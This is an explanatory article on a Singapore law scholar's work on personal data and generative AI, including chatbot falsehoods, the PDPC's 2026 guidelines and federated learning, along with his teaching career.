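Another difficulty is that owners can normally sell what they own, and someone short of money might permanently sell control of their medical history. Lee Pey Woan, who made a similar proposal in the same book, would allow owners to give up only part of their rights. Ownership is harder to apply to profiling. The man in the example supplied his name and age, but the network produced the guess about his health, so if making something is a ground for owning it, the network has a claim to the guess. Yip's chapter rejected the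 idea of information as property and proposed that companies holding personal data owe duties of loyalty like those of a doctor. Under such a duty, the network could not use the guess against him, whoever owned it.

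## Generative AI, shared machine learning and new posts, 2021–2026

The profiles that worried Chik in 2019 mostly stayed inside the companies that compiled them. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could enter a name and get a paragraph about that person, true or false. In *Generative artificial intelligence*, Chik (2024) discussed the dangers that such systems expose personal data and spread "false narratives about the person", as he put it in the subtitle.

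The 39-page article appeared in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* in July 2024. Chik explains how generative AI works and why it creates these problems, examines existing and expected law and policy, and suggests legal and non-legal measures. The article combines his work on the PDPA with his interest in false news, which he had treated as a question of data accuracy in 2017.

### How a chatbot exposes or invents personal data

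A chatbot runs on a language model, which a developer trains on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts. The finished model composes an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. It contains no list of people with facts beside their names.

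True personal data can leak in several ways. If a telephone number appeared beside its owner's name often enough in the training text, the number may be the most likely text to follow the name. Many chatbots search documents and quote from them, so a firm that connects one to its staff files can expose a salary that was never in the training text. Some companies also train later models on what users type.

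The same process also produces false claims. When a name is rare in the training text, no continuation has much support, and the model may produce something typical of similar passages that is false but as fluent as a true answer. Binns and Edwards (2024) point out in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that these systems often generate claims about real people even when nobody has explicitly asked for them.

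In August 2024, the American activist Robby Starbuck found false and damaging statements about himself in answers from Meta's chatbot, and he later sued the company. According to iAfrica, he complained that the statements continued for nine months after he first asked Meta to stop them. Meta seems to have eventually removed everything about him from the chatbot's text answers, but new falsehoods then appeared in its voice feature.

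Several Singapore laws could apply to such a case. Defamation law covers a false statement that damages someone's reputation, though it is unclear whether the publisher is the model's developer, the company offering the chatbot, or both. The Protection from Harassment Act lets the subject of a false statement ask a court to order its correction or removal. POFMA is of little use to a private person, because only a minister can invoke it.

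Under the PDPA, by contrast, a false statement need not damage anyone's reputation. But a 2023 Straits Times commentary on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) called the Act ill-suited to such material. The Act mainly targets the handling of data without consent, and its provisions on correcting data and withdrawing consent have many exceptions.

### A false conviction under the PDPA

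Suppose Grace Lim, an accountant, discovered a colleague's theft in 2019 and gave evidence at his trial, and newspapers named her in their reports. A company that runs an online directory of professionals offers visitors a chatbot built on another firm's model. A business owner looking for an accountant asks about Lim, and the chatbot answers that a court convicted her of theft in 2019.

The chatbot's answer is personal data because it is about an identifiable person and the PDPA's definition includes false data. The directory company did not ask for Lim's consent, so it needs an exception. The PDPA allows organisations to use publicly available personal data without consent. This exception probably covers the newspaper reports, but it does not fit the chatbot's answer well, since no public source reports a conviction that never happened.

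The company must also meet the reasonableness standard. A reasonable person might well accept a directory chatbot that lists an accountant's qualifications, but would be unlikely to accept one that provides unchecked criminal records.

The PDPA's duty of accuracy looks more promising, since the company is likely to disclose the answer to another organisation, the business owner. But the duty requires only a reasonable effort and applies to personal data that an organisation has collected. The company could argue that it never collected a conviction, and that its supplier collected only accurate newspaper reports.

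Lim can ask the company to correct the statement, but the exception for "derived" data, which prevented the man in the earlier example from correcting a guess about his health, may also block this request. The company could argue that the model derived the conviction from the reports. Lim has a good reply, because the exception applies only if the organisation possessed or controlled the original data, and the directory company never had the reports. The reply is weaker against the model's developer, which did have them. Lim would then have to argue that an invented conviction is not derived from anything.

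If Lim loses work, she can sue for the financial loss and, after *Reed v Bellingham*, for emotional distress. She would have to prove that a breach of the PDPA caused the loss or distress, but a potential client who reads the answer will probably hire someone else, and Lim may never find out why.

### The regulator's guidelines of 2026

On 2 June 2026, nearly two years after Chik's article, the PDPC published draft guidelines on personal data in generative AI. It consulted for a month and issued the final version on 20 July, under the heading of "responsible use" (PDPC 2026, press page). GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* reports that forty organisations responded, including Google, Meta and the Singapore bank DBS. The guidelines address some of the same issues as Chik's article, but that is no evidence that he influenced them.

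As of December 2026, the guidelines are final but advisory. Companies still cannot safely ignore them, because they interpret binding duties, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. In *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, Rajah & Tann Asia expects them to play a key role in deciding whether an organisation has broken the PDPA.

Developers obtain much of their training text by web scraping, the automated bulk copying of online pages. According to Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026), the draft said developers could rely on the exception for publicly available data when scraping personal data from pages open to everyone. The harder case was data behind a "digital barrier", such as a paywall, a password or a tool that blocks bots.

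Under the draft, a barrier did not by itself determine whether data was public. The developer had to consider the barrier's purpose and effect, the steps needed to get past it, and whether the same data was freely available elsewhere. The PDPC still regarded official registers that charge a fee as public, along with news sites that allow a few free articles and large forums that anyone can join.

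The final version keeps this test and adds more examples. A developer that relies on the exception in a doubtful case must also record its reasoning in writing. The PDPC treats a breach of the website's terms of use as a separate matter, so meeting the test does not excuse it. Chik argued in 2010 that such terms bind visitors who go further into a site after reasonable notice, so on his view a scraper could comply with the PDPA and still break a contract.

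The test favours developers because it depends on how easily other people could read a post, not on how the writer expected it to be used. Someone who described an illness on a large forum fifteen years ago did not expect a company to train a model on the post. The main remaining protection is the reasonableness standard, which applies even to public data and is the subject of Chik's 2022 article.

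The PDPC is stricter about data that a company holds on its own users. It no longer accepts the broad notices about "new product development" that companies used to rely on as a basis for consent to large-scale training or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). The company must say explicitly that it will use the data to develop AI.

According to *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* (Lee, 2026), the PDPC's reasons are that a model could expose sensitive data such as health and credit records, and that information is hard to remove or correct after training. The PDPA's limit on requiring consent as a condition of service also applies to training.

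The new notices are required where a company needs consent to train generative AI on personal data, though news reports described them as mandatory for any company that does such training. Drew Network Asia lists deemed consent and the exceptions for research and business improvement as alternatives. The PDPC seems to have relaxed the requirements for what the notices contain. In the draft, a notice had to explain at least what the model would do, which data it needed, how the company would use that data in training, and how to refuse. The final guidelines encourage companies to include these details but prescribe no format.

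The guidelines help Grace Lim most by clarifying whom to approach. A company that deploys a chatbot is primarily responsible for ensuring that it can meet the PDPA's requirements, so she can go to the directory company. The PDPC accepts that correcting a model is technically difficult but does not treat this as a general excuse.

Most of the practices it recommends, however, deal with inaccurate data going into a model. Organisations should check data when they collect it, clean their datasets and remove errors before retraining. None of this would help Lim, because the newspaper reports were accurate. Deleting them would remove the true account of what she did and leave the model with even less information.

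A filter on the chatbot's output would be more useful. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) lists filters among the final version's recommendations on correction, though Drew Network Asia's summary of the draft doesn't mention them. The directory company could use a filter to block any answer that connects Lim with a crime. But this would also block the true story that she exposed one, and other chatbots built on the same model would need their own filters.

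Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which aims to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The PDPC expects organisations to keep track of such techniques and adopt suitable ones as they mature. Overall, the PDPC has dealt much more fully with the use of personal data in training than with the false narratives in the second half of Chik's subtitle.

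Singapore also published voluntary guidelines for chatbot providers on 20 July. They recommend an information card that explains in plain language what a chatbot can and cannot do, how the provider may handle users' data, and how to report a problem. Google, Meta and several Singapore companies have committed to producing cards within 12 months, according to *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (Chng, 2026). This approach resembles the engagement with users that Chik called for in 2019. For someone in Lim's position, the reporting channel is the most valuable part, if somebody acts on the reports.

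### Training a model without pooling the data

From 2021, Chik worked with computer scientists to study federated learning, a way to avoid gathering personal data in one place. Much of the privacy risk in AI comes from gathering data this way.

Suppose two hospitals want a model that predicts a disease from patients' symptoms. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patient records, which changes the model's parameters. It keeps the records and sends back only the changes. The server combines them, usually by taking an average that gives more weight to the hospital with more records. If a hospital with 9,000 patients gets 0.50 for one parameter and a hospital with 1,000 gets 0.70, the combined value is 0.52. The server then sends out the updated model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

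The hospitals keep their records, but the updates can still contain traces of them. If a small hospital has one patient with a rare disease, someone who sees its update may be able to infer that the patient is there. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* that it is unsafe to assume the updates or the finished model are anonymous.

In the 2024 book chapter *Ethical considerations and legal issues relating to federated learning*, Chik and Florian Gamper of SMU discuss transparency and fairness, privacy, intellectual property, ownership of the system and its output, and governance.

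The weighted average favours the larger of the two hospitals, so the model may work less well for the smaller one's patients if they are older or poorer. Neither hospital can inspect the other's records to find out why. Both have contributed to the model, so it is unclear who owns it and whether one of them may sell it. They also need to agree on who is responsible if it misses a diagnosis.

Chik and Gamper's *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* (2025) starts from the problem that developers want more training data than they can get, but making more available endangers privacy. Chik and Gamper apply the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation to federated learning to find out whether it helps organisations comply with data protection law. They conclude that it can be effective, but doubt that organisations will use it widely enough to make much more data available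 unless policymakers and regulators support it.

Their conclusion does not automatically apply in Singapore, where the PDPA has its own consent rules and exceptions. A Singapore hospital that keeps its records in-house avoids disclosing them to its partner, but it still uses them to train the model, so it needs consent or an exception for that use.

Their doubt about adoption seems justified so far. The PDPC published a guide to federated learning, the kind of support they had in mind, on the same day as its generative AI guidelines. But GovInsider reports that by then only 11 organisations had put privacy-enhancing technologies of any kind into use in the government's sandboxes.

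This research overlapped with a larger project on collaborative machine learning, which ran from April 2021 to March 2025. Ng See-Kiong, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, led the project, with Chik as a co-principal investigator. Researchers from SMU, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley also took part. The national AI programme provided S$8.4 million, according to *Model Fusion for Personalized Federated Learning*, a collaborator's project page.

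In basic federated learning, everyone trains copies of one model. Ng's team wanted to let organisations share models they had built separately and in different ways. AI Singapore's *Creating Better Machine Learning Models through Sharing* describes the team's plans to overcome the distrust that stops organisations from sharing. Partners that contributed more would receive more, and a partner that regretted joining could have its contribution unlearned. The team also studied whether such sharing was legal and how to leave an audit trail for settling disputes.

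Ng said it was the first time he and his fellow data scientists had worked with lawyers. The legal questions affect the design. For example, a right to withdraw data means little if nobody can remove the data's influence from a trained model. The difficulty of removing that influence is also one reason chatbots are hard to correct.

### Healthcare, cybersecurity and teaching

Chik co-wrote another chapter on hospitals, about the legal governance of AI in healthcare devices and services in Singapore, for a 2024 research handbook. The distinction between devices and services matters in practice. Software that looks for tumours in a scan can count as a medical device, so its maker needs approval to sell it, while the hospital that uses it needs a licence for the care it provides. A mistaken diagnosis may therefore raise questions about both the product and how doctors used it.

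In 2025 Chik published *Foundations of Cybersecurity Law in Singapore*, also with co-authors. He had covered part of the subject the previous July in a *Singapore Law Gazette* article on how the country's cybersecurity policy and law developed. His interest in the subject goes back to at least 2006, when he spoke about computer crime legislation at a conference in Edinburgh. In 2007 he wrote about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords and other details.

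Chik became the main principal investigator of the CAIDG grant in 2022. SMU had announced it as a five-year award, but it ran for six years and ended in September 2024. He stopped being deputy director the same year. The centre is now called the Centre for Digital Law.

At Singapore Management University, Chik teaches information and communications technology law, and privacy and data protection law, to students on the LLB and the JD, a law degree for graduates of other subjects. He also teaches a master's course on global and Asian trends in technology law. He has coordinated the school's law and technology track since 2022. The university also lists entertainment law among his courses.

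Since 2022 he has also taught at the AGC-Legal Service Academy, which trains government lawyers, as a professorial fellow. AGC stands for the Attorney-General's Chambers, his first employer. His curriculum vitae from Singapore Management University lists five talks at the academy between April 2022 and November 2024, on subjects ranging from AI ethics to computer crime. In January 2024, six months before his article on generative AI appeared, he spoke there about the legal issues in developing and deploying the technology.

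In 2026 Chik became director of the SMU Law Academy, which offers seminars and certificate courses to practising lawyers. He had long contributed to its programme, including to a 2018 seminar on the PDPA's first four years and, from 2022, to a technology law certificate for in-house lawyers.
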